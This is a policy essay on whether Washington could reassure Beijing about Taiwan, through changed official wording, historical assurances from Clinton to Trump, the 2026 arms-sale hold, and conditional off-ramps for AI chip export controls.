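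In *Smoke and Mirrors on the Taiwan Question*, a commentary on the 2025 strategy for the Chinese state-run magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2025) called the American posture "markedly more aggressive" than before. Liang noticed the passage on semiconductors and even found meaning in the strategy's use of "China" where Biden's had used "PRC". Advocates of restraint can take some encouragement from this, because it shows that at least some Chinese readers go through these texts word by word.

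But Liang then compared the words with events. Trump told Xi in a phone call on November 25, 2025 that he understood how much Taiwan mattered to China, and a week later he signed a law requiring regular reviews of the limits on official dealings with Taipei. Washington was also pressing Taiwan to move chip production to America. Liang concluded that the United States was bluffing and looking for a way out, and so saw both a growing threat and a coming retreat in the same strategy. Liang writes for foreign readers in a state magazine and may not reflect what Xi's advisers think. If they reason similarly, though, they would probably give little weight to the removal of a phrase while arms sales, laws and presidential phone calls sent conflicting signals.

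Exact wording may not survive translation either. Liang quotes a statement that preventing conflict is "best achieved by maintaining overwhelming military superiority", but the corresponding English reads "ideally by preserving military overmatch". This difference is small, but American policy on Taiwan often depends on differences of about this size.

Experiments have not established how much wording matters. The study by Cebul and colleagues tested the effect of past conduct, not of wording. In a survey experiment in China published in 2018, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that some official Chinese justifications for backing down in an imagined crisis reduced public disapproval. This gives some reason to think that Chinese leaders could persuade the public to accept restraint, perhaps more easily if Washington were not boasting at the time. But it doesn't show that changing American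 wording would alter what those leaders believe about American aims.

### What officials would drop, and what they could say instead

Glaser's own advice shows how difficult such statements would be to draft. In 2023 she and her co-authors asked officials not to imply that Taiwan is a strategic asset essential to American security. In the Brookings Institution's *The role of diplomacy in US management of cross-Strait relations* (March 2026), she wants presidents to assure Xi that Taiwan is not a tool for containing China, but also to explain to Americans why the island matters. One of her three reasons is its chip production. She acknowledges that officials have probably avoided such explanations for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

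The two pieces of advice are compatible if officials present the chips as a reason to avoid war and not as a reason to keep Taiwan and China apart. Glaser mostly does this, writing that a conflict would disrupt chip production and hurt the world economy. The replacements below follow her reasoning, but their wording is only illustrative.

| Existing language | What Beijing could infer | Possible replacement |
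|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is a "critical node" in the island chain | Washington would oppose even a peaceful union | The United States wants peace in the strait and will accept any settlement that both sides reach peacefully and Taiwan's people approve |
| Taiwan matters for its "dominance of semiconductor production" | China must never control the factories | A war would stop production on which every economy depends, including China's |
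| AI is "a race to achieve global dominance" | The aim is power over China | The United States wants to lead in AI for its own prosperity and security |
| AI needs a "Manhattan Project-like program" | AI is a decisive weapon | The government should fund advanced AI research and test the results for dangers |

The administration has already softened one word, though its reason is unclear. The White House's *AI Action Plan* says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will reap "broad economic and military benefits", while the government's web page for the plan describes the benefits as "economic and security". The page still uses the phrase "global dominance" one sentence earlier.

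A president who wanted restraint could impose much of it on the executive branch, which reviews its officials' speeches and testimony before they deliver them. The branch can also correct itself, as the White House did in 2021 when it admitted an "honest mistake" after including the flag of the Republic of China in a tweet about vaccines. But no one clears what a president says to reporters, as Biden's remarks on defending Taiwan showed. Restraint on Taiwan and restraint on AI may also depend on the same people. When Rubio and two other officials signed the Action Plan in July 2025, he was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Glaser and colleagues had wanted a speech on the one-China policy from the holders of those two posts.

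Congress and AI companies would be much harder to persuade to tone down their language. Axios (2025) described a "broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China", and candidates have little to gain by resisting it. AI companies have a commercial reason to talk about a race with China. In its March 2025 advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that firms use such warnings to resist regulation. If he is right, staying quiet would deprive them of a useful argument. No president could control what politicians and companies say about China, and it would be a bad idea to try. The president could say that they do not speak for the government, but Beijing might not believe it.

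### Is talk too cheap to matter?

Critics can object that an insincere government could fake restraint as easily as it could make a soothing statement. That is true, but careless talk may still do damage, because when a government undercuts its official position, the statement tends to sound like an admission.

The earlier example with invented numbers can be extended to show the asymmetry. Suppose Beijing is 50% sure that Washington is insincere about the one-China policy, and that 30% of insincere governments but only 10% of sincere ones would let an official call Taiwan a critical node. Hearing the phrase raises Beijing's suspicion to 75%, while not hearing it lowers suspicion only to about 44%. If a government has already used the phrase but does not repeat it at the next opportunity, suspicion falls only from 75% to 70%. On these numbers, restraint prevents a good deal of harm but builds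 little trust, and it works less well for a government that has already used the phrase, as the United States has.

Beijing can also see American capabilities and plans for itself. Ratner testified that a war over Taiwan is the "pacing scenario", the one against which the Pentagon measures its forces. In the Brookings Institution's *A strategy for staying out*, Jennifer Kavanagh argues that this focus makes Taiwan's separation look like an American goal, whatever the stated policy. She also disputes Taiwan's value as a strategic asset. She thinks that bases on the island would give China only modest military advantages, and she cites industry estimates that the United States could make about 30% of the most advanced chips by 2032. If she is right, officials could stop calling Taiwan a strategic asset because the claim is mistaken, which is a more convincing reason than tact. If she is wrong,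 American silence will not hide the strategic motive, because Chinese planners already know where Taiwan is and who TSMC's customers are.

A more serious objection is that describing Taiwan as a strategic asset may help deterrence. A threat to fight for Taiwan is easier to believe from a government that says it has vital interests there. Glaser and colleagues thought the United States would lose little by dropping such talk, because Beijing has long expected Washington to intervene. That assumption was safer in 2023, before Trump called arms for Taiwan a negotiating chip. If Chinese leaders have begun to doubt that the United States would fight, saying less about why Taiwan matters could add to the doubt.

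This is a good reason to keep explaining why an attack would harm the United States, but officials can do that without suggesting that peaceful unification would harm it too. Kuo and colleagues want clear red lines and credible threats, but a red line is about China's actions, so officials can draw one without calling Taiwan a strategic asset. Talk of an AI race does even less to deter Beijing. If superior technology deters Beijing, it does so because the United States has it, whether or not anyone calls it dominance.

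On its own, restraint is worth trying mainly because it requires the United States to give up so little. The best place to begin is with the executive branch's talk of Taiwan as a strategic asset. A future National Security Strategy could replace the sentence on the Second Island Chain with one on the damage a war would do, without removing any missiles from Taiwan. Beijing is unlikely to change its plans in response, but Chinese officials who argue for patience might have one less American quotation to explain away.

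## Which promises about Taiwan's status could Washington give, and have they worked before?

Even if American officials stopped calling Taiwan a strategic asset, they would still need to tell Beijing something about the island's future. Presidents have relied on four main statements, some made in public and some in private letters. The best available evidence on whether such promises calm Beijing is what happened after presidents made them, but that evidence is weaker than either side of the debate tends to admit.

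### Four statements, from weakest to strongest

The mildest promise is that the United States opposes *unilateral changes* to the status quo by either side. Washington would have to object if Taipei declared independence or if Beijing used force, but would take no view on how the dispute should end. Washington also keeps the right to decide what counts as a change. James Kelly, then the State Department's senior official for East Asia, told Congress in 2004 that the United States opposed moves that would alter the status quo "as we define it".

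A promise *not to support independence* goes further because it singles out Taipei. Washington would not recognise a Taiwanese state or back its admission to the United Nations, but it would not have to stop Taipei from seeking either. Bonnie Glaser's 2023 proposal in the New York Times, which Daniel McIntyre discussed in the Taipei Times, paired this promise with one not to revive the old US defence treaty with Taiwan. Both would depend on China refraining from force.

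The promise to *accept any peaceful outcome that Taiwan's people agree to* is mainly about unification. Washington would have to stand aside if Taiwan chose to join China, even though that would put TSMC's factories under Beijing's authority. None of the four statements mentions AI, but this one comes closest to answering the suspicion that AI has given the United States a reason to keep Taiwan separate. Glaser and colleagues want a senior official to make the promise in a formal speech. The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro proposed saying more bluntly that Washington does not "oppose the island's peaceful unification with China". The Quincy Institute would add that the settlement must be uncoerced, which matters because Beijing could call a surrender under blockade peaceful.

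Beijing may not value this promise much, because Taiwan's consent looks so unlikely. A 2019 Taiwanese law requires a political agreement with Beijing to win a three-quarters vote in the legislature and then the approval of more than half of all eligible voters. In National Chengchi University's long-running polls, fewer than one person in ten favours unification, whether now or later.

Xi has asked Washington to *oppose* independence. Jennifer Welch, who handled China and Taiwan on the National Security Council under Biden and Trump, thinks the change of verb would matter. She told Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*, that "opposing" implies an active effort to contain the forces that Beijing regards as pro-independence. Beijing defines those forces broadly. It already calls Lai a "Taiwan independence diehard", although he has not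 formally declared independence. It could therefore cite an American promise of opposition whenever he gave a speech it disliked.

Washington could not promise to oppose independence in all cases and still claim to accept any peaceful outcome, because the promise would also cover independence that Beijing had agreed to, however unlikely that is. The Quincy Institute avoids this problem by asking Washington to oppose only a *unilateral* move by Taipei to formal independence.

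| Statement | What Washington would have to do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| No unilateral changes by either side | Object to a declaration of independence or an attack | Decide for itself what counts as a change |
| No support for independence | Withhold recognition and help | Stay silent if Taipei edges toward independence |
| Acceptance of any peaceful outcome that Taiwan's people agree to | Stand aside if Taiwan chooses unification | Reject a settlement reached under coercion |
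| Opposition to independence | Work against it, probably by putting pressure on Taipei | Sell arms, though Beijing would call this inconsistent |

### From the 1995 visa to the "three noes"

In April 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told his Chinese counterpart that a visit by Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, would be inconsistent with Washington's unofficial relations with the island. The House then voted 396–0 and the Senate 97–1 to urge President Bill Clinton to let Lee attend a reunion at Cornell University, where he had earned his doctorate. Clinton granted the visa in May, so Christopher's assurance lasted only a few weeks.

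Beijing recalled its ambassador, broke off talks with Taipei and, in July, fired missiles into the sea north of Taiwan. In August Clinton sent a private letter to Jiang Zemin, then China's leader. According to several published accounts, he promised to "oppose" Taiwan's independence, the same verb Xi now wants. The letter did not end the crisis. In March 1996, shortly before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, China fired more missiles into waters off the island's two main ports. Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and Lee won with 54% of the vote.

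A bigger crisis followed the strongest wording, which counts against assurance, but the letter may have failed for other reasons. Clinton had just gone back on Christopher's word, so Beijing had little reason to trust a secret letter from him. The American threat was also unclear. When Chinese officers asked the Pentagon official Joseph Nye in November 1995 how the United States would respond to an attack on Taiwan, he replied that neither side knew, because it would depend on the circumstances. Beijing also aimed the March launches partly at Taiwan's voters, whose choice a letter to Jiang could not affect.

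Clinton made a milder promise in Shanghai on June 30, 1998. He said the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, or "two Chinas" or "one Taiwan, one China", or Taiwan's membership in any organisation that requires statehood. His officials had said this before, but no president had said it publicly in China. Commentators called his remarks the "three noes".

Beijing welcomed them. In October Taiwan's chief negotiator, Koo Chen-fu, went to Beijing and met Jiang, and the two sides planned a return visit. Beijing had offered to reopen talks in February, four months before Clinton spoke, so his words may not have led to the meeting.

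Taipei reacted by looking for ways to strengthen Taiwan's claim to sovereignty. A group of Lee's advisers, led by the future president Tsai Ing-wen, began work on this in August 1998, and in July 1999 Lee described relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state relations". Beijing cancelled the return visit. In February 2000 it announced that Taiwan's indefinite refusal to negotiate would be a new ground for using force. Clinton responded within days that any settlement would need "the assent of the people of Taiwan". That condition, which is now part of the promise to accept a peaceful outcome, was therefore partly an assurance to Taipei.

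Lee also made his statement to establish Taiwan's equal standing before Beijing's negotiator arrived, but the sequence fits the critics' warning that a promise to Beijing can make Taipei assert itself. In July 1998 both houses of Congress passed resolutions reaffirming American commitments to Taiwan, with one dissenting vote in total, so Beijing could see that the president did not speak for everyone.

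### Bush and Chen Shui-bian

Lee's successor, Chen Shui-bian, came from the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which leans toward independence. President George W. Bush supported him at first, saying in April 2001 that the United States would do "whatever it took" to help Taiwan defend itself. But late in 2003 Chen, who was running for re-election, planned a referendum calling on China to withdraw the missiles it had aimed at the island. On December 9, with China's premier beside him at the White House, Bush said he opposed any unilateral decision by either side to change the status quo. He added that Chen's "comments and actions" suggested he was willing to make one.

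The rebuke was a politically harder signal to send than Clinton's statement. Chen went ahead with the referendum but softened the question, asking whether Taiwan should buy more anti-missile weapons if China refused to withdraw the missiles it had aimed at Taiwan. He narrowly won re-election in March 2004, but the referendum failed because only about 45% of voters took part and the law required half. In May he promised that his plans for a new constitution would not change Taiwan's sovereignty or territory.

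Beijing held no missile tests before that election, but it had reasons for holding back besides the rebuke. Its launches in 1996 had not hurt Lee, and a stern warning from its premier in 2000 had not stopped Chen. The rebuke also did not lead to lasting restraint. China passed the Anti-Secession Law in March 2005, and the Pentagon's count of short-range missiles opposite Taiwan rose from about 450 in 2003 to about 1,000 by early 2008.

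Chen's plan for a referendum on joining the United Nations under the name "Taiwan" was a second test. China's leader, Hu Jintao, told Bush in September 2007 that the next two years would be "highly dangerous". Bush's officials objected in public for months, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice called the plan "provocative" that December. In March 2008, turnout for the referendum was only 36%, again too low for a valid result, and the Kuomintang's Ma Ying-jeou won the presidency with 58% of the vote. China stayed calm, and talks between the two sides resumed in June after a gap of nearly ten years.

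American objections probably helped to keep Beijing patient, because they gave Hu a reason to leave the problem to Washington. They may have mattered less in Taiwan, where corruption scandals had damaged Chen's party. It had lost the legislative election heavily in January, and two unrelated referendums held the same day had failed because of low turnout. Ma's victory also explains the talks better than anything Washington said.

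Even so, the Bush years are the best historical evidence for the advocates of assurance. Bush tied his statements to something Taipei was doing, and he had already made the threat to defend Taiwan unusually clear. One of those advocates, Thomas Christensen, was the State Department official who argued against the referendum in 2007, so he knows from the inside how the policy worked, but he is also judging his own work.

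### From a deleted sentence to the Shenzhen meeting

On February 13, 2025, a few weeks into Trump's second term, the State Department removed the sentence "we do not support Taiwan independence" from its online fact sheet about the island. It added that China and Taiwan should settle their differences without coercion and in a manner acceptable to people on both sides. Taipei welcomed the new text, while Beijing accused Washington of backpedalling and demanded a correction. The department called the update routine and said the one-China policy remained in place. It had deleted the same sentence in May 2022 and restored it about a month later.

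Whatever the department's motive, this was the kind of omission that worries Glaser and colleagues. Later in 2025, China privately asked the administration to declare that it "opposes" Taiwan independence, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Gan and Jiang. The deletion can't have created that demand, because Xi had already made it to Biden at their last meeting, in November 2024.

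When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Xi warned that the two countries could see "clashes and even conflicts" if Washington mishandled Taiwan. Trump did not change the wording of American policy at the summit, although many observers had feared he would, according to the Associated Press's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026). But he alarmed Taipei in an interview that aired just afterwards by saying that an arms sale to the island depended on China. Jacques deLisle, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), thought the summit and a run of visits by Taiwanese opposition politicians had produced an "unstrategic ambiguity" about American commitments, but he advised against reading much into any single episode.

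Xi made his demand public at the White House on September 24, when he urged Trump to "adhere to the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence". The word "adhere" implied that Washington already held that position. Chinese state media released the remark hours before the rest of their account. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution said the "acid test" would be what Trump said rather than what Xi urged him to say.

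For two months Trump said very little about Taiwan. He told reporters that he and Xi "didn't talk about it too much", and the White House's fact sheet on the summit did not mention Taiwan, as Chew reported. The ambassador in Beijing, David Perdue, restated the policy on September 25, telling CNBC that Trump had changed nothing, including the Taiwan Relations Act. "We don't want coercion. We don't support independence," he said, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official*. The State Department had deleted the statement on independence, and Perdue repeated it to Beijing in a television interview.

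The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said that the United States "does not support 'Taiwan independence'", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. If that account is accurate, Trump gave Xi the traditional assurance in person and withheld the stronger one. Xinhua did not report that Xi repeated his demand for the word "oppose".

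Its English text quotes Xi telling the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. In ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026), which also quotes Xinhua, Washington must "keep doing the right thing". The first version sounds like a complaint and the second almost like approval, so translation can obscure Beijing's messages as well as Washington's.

Two weeks later, there is no sign that Trump's words have changed Chinese behaviour. This is unsurprising, because they restored a phrase that Beijing had heard for decades. The meeting probably did more to stop the phrase's absence from causing further trouble than to build new trust.

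### The arms package as a bargaining chip

Trump has held back $14 billion of weapons for Taiwan since the May summit, which may have been his most consequential message to Beijing about the island in 2026. The package includes Patriot missiles, a command and control system and a radar with all-round coverage, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026). Taiwan wants them for the T-Dome, a layered air defence system. Its parliament passed a $25 billion spending bill in May that should help pay for them.

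Asked that month whether he would approve the sale, Trump said, "I'm holding that in abeyance and it depends on China." He called it "a very good negotiating chip". He did not say what he wanted in return, though he was pushing Beijing to buy more American goods and put pressure on Iran.

Politicians and officials have kept predicting a decision on the arms package, but the White House was still holding it on November 19. In August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in the House, expected Trump to submit it to Congress soon and said that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). ABC News reports that Congress approved the package in January, which may refer to the informal review that committee leaders usually carry out before the president formally notifies Congress of a sale. *Arms,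 chips and communiqués* (2026) reports that Beijing is believed to have warned, shortly before the September summit, that it would call off the meeting if Washington approved the sale. In October an American official said the chances of splitting the package into smaller parts had "gone way up".

China may not be the whole explanation. Officials said in May that they were checking whether American stockpiles could cover both Taiwan and the war in Iran, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June that the package was "under review". Trump had also approved a record $11.1 billion sale the previous December, which is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to abandon the island. There is also a precedent from 2008, when Bush's administration froze arms sales for months and then approved more than $6 billion of them in October.

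Whether the hold breaks the Six Assurances depends on how strictly one reads them. Reagan told Taipei that Washington had not *agreed* to consult Beijing before selling arms. Perdue said in September that Trump and Xi "continue to talk" about future sales to Taiwan (Finley, 2026, *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*). Talking to Xi is arguably not the same as agreeing to consult him. But the distinction would do little to reassure Taipei, which wanted the assurance to keep Beijing from influencing the decision, and Trump has said that the current decision depends on China.

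The hold is even harder to reconcile with the Taiwan Relations Act, which is a law rather than a presidential message. The act has the president and Congress decide what to sell "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan", and China's purchases of American goods have nothing to do with those needs. But the act sets no deadline, so Trump can delay sales without openly refusing them.

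Xi has relied on the communiqué of August 1982. Sources told Reuters before the September summit that he would invoke it to press Trump to halt arms sales to Taiwan, perhaps at the National Archives, which the two leaders toured, according to AsiaOne's *Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* (2026). But Washington can cite an internal memorandum from the same day as the communiqué, in which Reagan wrote that American willingness to reduce sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution.

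Advocates of assurance should not count the hold on the arms sale as a trial of their idea. An assurance is given without asking for anything in return, whereas Trump has offered to trade. His offer leaves Taipei afraid that he will make a deal and Beijing unsure what it has been promised. The hold also delays weapons that Taiwan would need in a war, which makes it one of the concessions that Kuo and colleagues warned about. Worse, if Beijing did threaten to cancel the summit, it may conclude that the threat stopped the sale.

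### What Taiwan could lose

Taipei has mostly stayed calm in public. After Trump's remarks in May, the presidential office said that American policy remained unchanged and that Taiwan's status as a "sovereign, independent, democratic country" was self-evident. Defence Minister Wellington Koo said in September that Washington had assured him its policy was unchanged and had not notified Taiwan of any change to arms sales, according to the Associated Press's *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026).

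Other officials have shown some worry. Asked whether the decision on the arms package could slip again, Deputy Foreign Minister Francois Wu replied, "Of course, if we can get guarantees, that would be best." He also listed the chip industry among the American interests that arms sales protect. That is a natural argument for Taipei to make to Trump, but advocates of assurance want American officials to stop making it.

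Taiwan has reason to watch Washington's wording closely. When the White House's September fact sheet recalled that "the United States and China were allies in World War II", Taipei protested that the ally was the Republic of China, which is still Taiwan's official name, and not the People's Republic. Welch had predicted that China would use a switch to "oppose" to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support. Chinese media have already begun to use the milder "does not support" in this way. Two days after Shenzhen, the state-run China News Service used Trump's words against Lai and quoted a vice-chairman of the Kuomintang, Hsiao Hsu-tsen, who said that Washington and Beijing were reaching an ever clearer consensus on Taiwan.

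McIntyre argues that such a loss of confidence could weaken deterrence. Polls consistently show that people in Taiwan are more willing to resist an invasion when they believe the United States would back them. If an American promise to Beijing weakens that belief, Chinese leaders may expect a quick victory and be more willing to invade.

The invented scale used earlier can show when this would outweigh the benefit. Suppose Beijing sees a 45% chance of losing Taiwan if it waits, so waiting has an expected harm of 45. It puts the harm of war at 60 if Taiwan fights hard and 10 if Taiwan gives up quickly, and sees an 80% chance of a hard fight. War then has an expected harm of 50, so Beijing waits. Now suppose an American promise lowers the perceived chance of losing Taiwan to 40%, which reduces the expected harm of waiting to 40. If the promise also demoralises Taiwan, and Beijing now sees only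 a 50% chance of a hard fight, the expected harm of war falls to 35 and Beijing attacks. If Beijing instead puts the chance of a hard fight above 60%, it keeps waiting.

Nobody knows how much new wording would change the real number. "Does not support independence" probably changes it very little, because people in Taiwan have heard it from American officials since the 1990s. A new promise to *oppose* independence could do more damage, and so could a year without the missiles. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, described the prospect of bargaining over arms as one of Taiwan's "nightmare scenarios", in which others negotiate about the island without including it.

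Critics also expect each concession to bring another demand, but the record only partly supports them. In 2000 Beijing added a new ground for war less than two years after Clinton's "three noes", though Lee had given it a pretext. In 2026 Xi made his demand in public four months after Trump held back the arms, but he had been making it in private since before Trump took office. In 2008 Beijing got much of what it wanted from Bush and became easier to deal with, at least while it liked the government in Taipei. Beijing seems to ask for as much as it thinks it can get. That is a reason for Washington to decide on its wording in advance and stick to it, rather than improvise at a summit while an arms sale is pending.

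### What Beijing and Taipei could offer in return

Glaser and colleagues want assurances from Beijing and Taipei as well as Washington. They ask Beijing to respect the strait's centreline again and to amend the Anti-Secession Law. They ask Taipei to avoid steps toward formal independence, and in 2023 they suggested that Lai, if he won the presidency, should consider suspending the clause in his party's 1991 charter that calls for an independent republic. The Quincy Institute wants the United States and China to work out "mutual, verifiable" accommodations through a strategic dialogue.

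Beijing's offers have mostly been spoken and vague. In October 2002 Jiang reportedly told Bush that China might freeze or reduce its missiles facing Taiwan if Washington restrained its arms sales. Bush did not accept the offer, which would have required bargaining with Beijing over those sales. American officials said that Xi told Biden in November 2023 that he had no plans to attack in 2027 or 2035. Trump said in August 2025 that Xi had promised never to invade while Trump was president. Even if Xi said exactly that, he never put it in writing, and the promise expires when Trump's term ends in January 2029.

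In September 2026, Xi instead offered better relations with the United States in return for American restraint, rather than less pressure on Taiwan. He told Trump that handling Taiwan prudently would "lay a solid foundation for strategic cooperation" between their countries. At Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The plan could in principle include matching promises about the strait, but Xinhua mentioned none.

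Taipei has made more promises, and more detailed ones. In his inaugural address in May 2000, Chen said that as long as Beijing did not intend to use force, he would not declare independence, change Taiwan's official name, write Lee's "state-to-state" formula into the constitution or hold a referendum on independence. He also promised not to abolish the council and guidelines that committed Taiwan to eventual unification. Beijing kept adding missiles, and in 2006 Chen suspended the council and the guidelines. Tsai Ing-wen promised in 2016 to conduct relations with the mainland under the Republic of China's constitution, which predates the split. Beijing called this an incomplete answer and cut off official contact within weeks.

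Lai took office without suspending the independence clause. In May 2024 he promised to "neither yield nor provoke" and to maintain the status quo. In the same speech he said that the Republic of China and the People's Republic "are not subordinate to each other". Three days later China began large military exercises around the island.

Beijing demands that Taipei accept some version of one China, and it does not treat these promises as equivalent. The DPP will not accept one China, but the Kuomintang already does in a loose form, and its chair, Cheng Li-wun, visited Beijing in April 2026. Taiwan's next presidential election is in January 2028. If Chinese leaders think the Kuomintang can win, they have a reason to wait, whatever Washington says. If the party loses a fourth presidential election in a row, after 2016, 2020 and 2024, an American promise to accept any peaceful outcome will seem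 even emptier to them.

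## Can export controls carry an off-ramp that Beijing would believe?

A new American rule that made it harder for Chinese companies to rent AI chips abroad took effect in November 2026, on the same day that Trump told Xi the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. Xi could reasonably have wondered which better reflected American intentions. Advocates of reassurance want export controls to come with an off-ramp, a condition stated in advance for easing or lifting them. Beijing would then have some reason to see the controls as a response to its conduct rather than a permanent effort to hold China back with the help of factories in Taiwan.

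### What an off-ramp needs

A working off-ramp has five parts:

- a stated purpose, so that both governments know which problem the restriction addresses;
- a condition that China can meet without giving up more than the relief is worth to it;
- a way to verify that China has met the condition;
- an official who has the power to lift the restriction, and whose successors will probably leave it lifted;
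- a way to restore the restriction if China stops complying, so that Washington can afford to lift it.

A modest off-ramp has worked before. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs the controls, keeps a public list of foreign buyers whose use of American goods it has been unable to check. In October 2022 it warned that these buyers would face harsher restrictions if their governments kept blocking inspections. China's commerce ministry began to cooperate, and BIS removed about two dozen Chinese organisations from the list that December and 27 more the following August. The condition was plain, a single office could add or remove names, and Beijing gave up little by letting a few inspectors in. China would have to give up much more to meet the terms of the AI chip controls, and those terms are not always clear.

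### A named use or a general lead

One of the two main reasons American officials have given for the chip controls is to keep the chips out of Chinese military use. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the rule of November 2026, lists the uses the bureau fears, including weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and cyber-espionage. China could in principle meet a condition based on such a list. Its weapons laboratories could stop buying the chips, for example, and civilian buyers could open their data centres to inspectors.

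The other reason is to stay ahead. In September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Trump's officials loosened the controls in January 2026 but kept this aim. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority". China could satisfy such a control only by agreeing to stay behind, and every easing would shrink the lead the control is meant to protect.

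| Part of the off-ramp | Control on a named military use | Control that preserves a general lead |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep chips out of weapons design, for example | Keep China's computing power well below America's |
| Condition | The military and its suppliers stop acquiring the chips | China accepts second place |
| Verification | Inspections of buyers and data centres | Estimates of China's entire chip supply |
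| Power to lift | Commerce can approve individual licences | Commerce has the power, but using it defeats the purpose |
| Restoration | Stop new sales | Stop new sales, though China keeps the ground it has gained |

Washington chose the broader aim partly for a practical reason. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the first controls by CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that controls cannot effectively target the military alone because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the armed forces access to the best commercial AI. Sam Bresnick, a Georgetown University researcher who helped to write the 2025 warning about Taiwan's silicon shield, gives an example in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026). He notes that DeepSeek trains its models on American hardware and that its name appears repeatedly in the Chinese military's procurement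 documents. An inspector could account for every chip in DeepSeek's data centres and still miss this military use, because the army would be using the finished model and not the chips.

A condition that covered finished models would have to bar Chinese developers from supplying them to China's military. Beijing would almost certainly refuse, and it could not enforce such a ban anyway, because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download.

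Still, officials can distinguish between uses when they want to. In the November rule, BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. The exemption depends on data centres knowing what their customers do, since the same chips could recommend videos one day and train a model the next.

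The many conditions in the January rule apply to companies. To sell Nvidia's H200 or a similar chip to China, an exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer, and that its shipments to China will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised users. A Chinese company can therefore qualify for a licence, but the Chinese government can do nothing to earn wider easing or protect the licences from cancellation. Even the conditions on companies are hard to enforce, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

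### The assurance dilemma

Even if Washington stated a condition that China could meet, Beijing would still have to believe that meeting it would bring relief, and American efforts to enforce the controls would make this harder. This is Pauly's assurance dilemma: whatever a government does to make its threat more credible also makes it harder to believe that it will spare a rival that complies. To make the chip controls effective, Washington has recruited the Netherlands and Japan, whose firms build chipmaking machines, and repeatedly closed loopholes. These steps persuade Beijing that the controls will hurt, but they also create regulations and allied commitments that would be awkward to unwind if China complied.

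In a book-length version of the argument, Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, cites studies in which American threats succeeded only 18% to 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. He thinks that neglect of assurance helps to explain the failures. He found an average of thirteen times as many threats as assurances in the National Security Strategies published from 1987 to 2021. He also identifies several reasons why a target expects punishment even if it gives in, and suggests a remedy for each:

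- The target faces several demands at once, so it can concede on one and suffer for another. The remedy is to attach a separate penalty to each demand. Washington would have to say which chip controls respond to military use and which preserve its lead.
- Several parties can punish the target, and a deal with one does not bind the rest. The remedy is to show control over possible spoilers. For chips these include Congress, rival government departments and the next president.
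- A concession may reveal something that invites new demands. If China let inspectors count the chips in its data centres, Washington could use the count to set tighter limits. The remedy is to tell the target what one already knows. American officials could begin with the Chinese army's procurement documents, thousands of which are public.

In the 2024 article, Pauly's main example of how assurance can work is the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. After international inspectors confirmed that Iran had complied, Washington lifted its nuclear sanctions in January 2016. It kept its sanctions over Iran's support for terrorism and human rights abuses, much as Pauly recommends, so Iran could get relief on one issue without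 settling all of them. The deal also allowed the other parties to restore United Nations sanctions if Iran cheated.

In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and reimposed the sanctions, even though the off-ramp was complete on paper and inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. President Barack Obama had lifted the sanctions but could not make his successor keep them lifted. Chinese officials know this history well, because China was a party to the agreement.

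### What Beijing could learn from the changes since 2022

The controls of October 2022 restricted chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower links, which stayed within the limit. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, BIS had put too much weight on link speed and had underestimated how much developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese foundry SMIC, although the controls had aimed to hold Chinese foundries at the less advanced 14 or 16 nanometres. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in a policy brief from ICLE, a law and economics centre, wrote that close observers were not surprised, because SMIC had made a 7-nanometre chip a year earlier.

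In October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits to cover the slower versions of Nvidia's chips too. *All In*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, found the new package more ambitious than the first. Washington could say it had only repaired a badly drawn rule, but to Beijing it looked as if staying within an American limit gave no protection against a stricter one. Both descriptions are fair, because nobody had said what China would get in return for staying within the limit.

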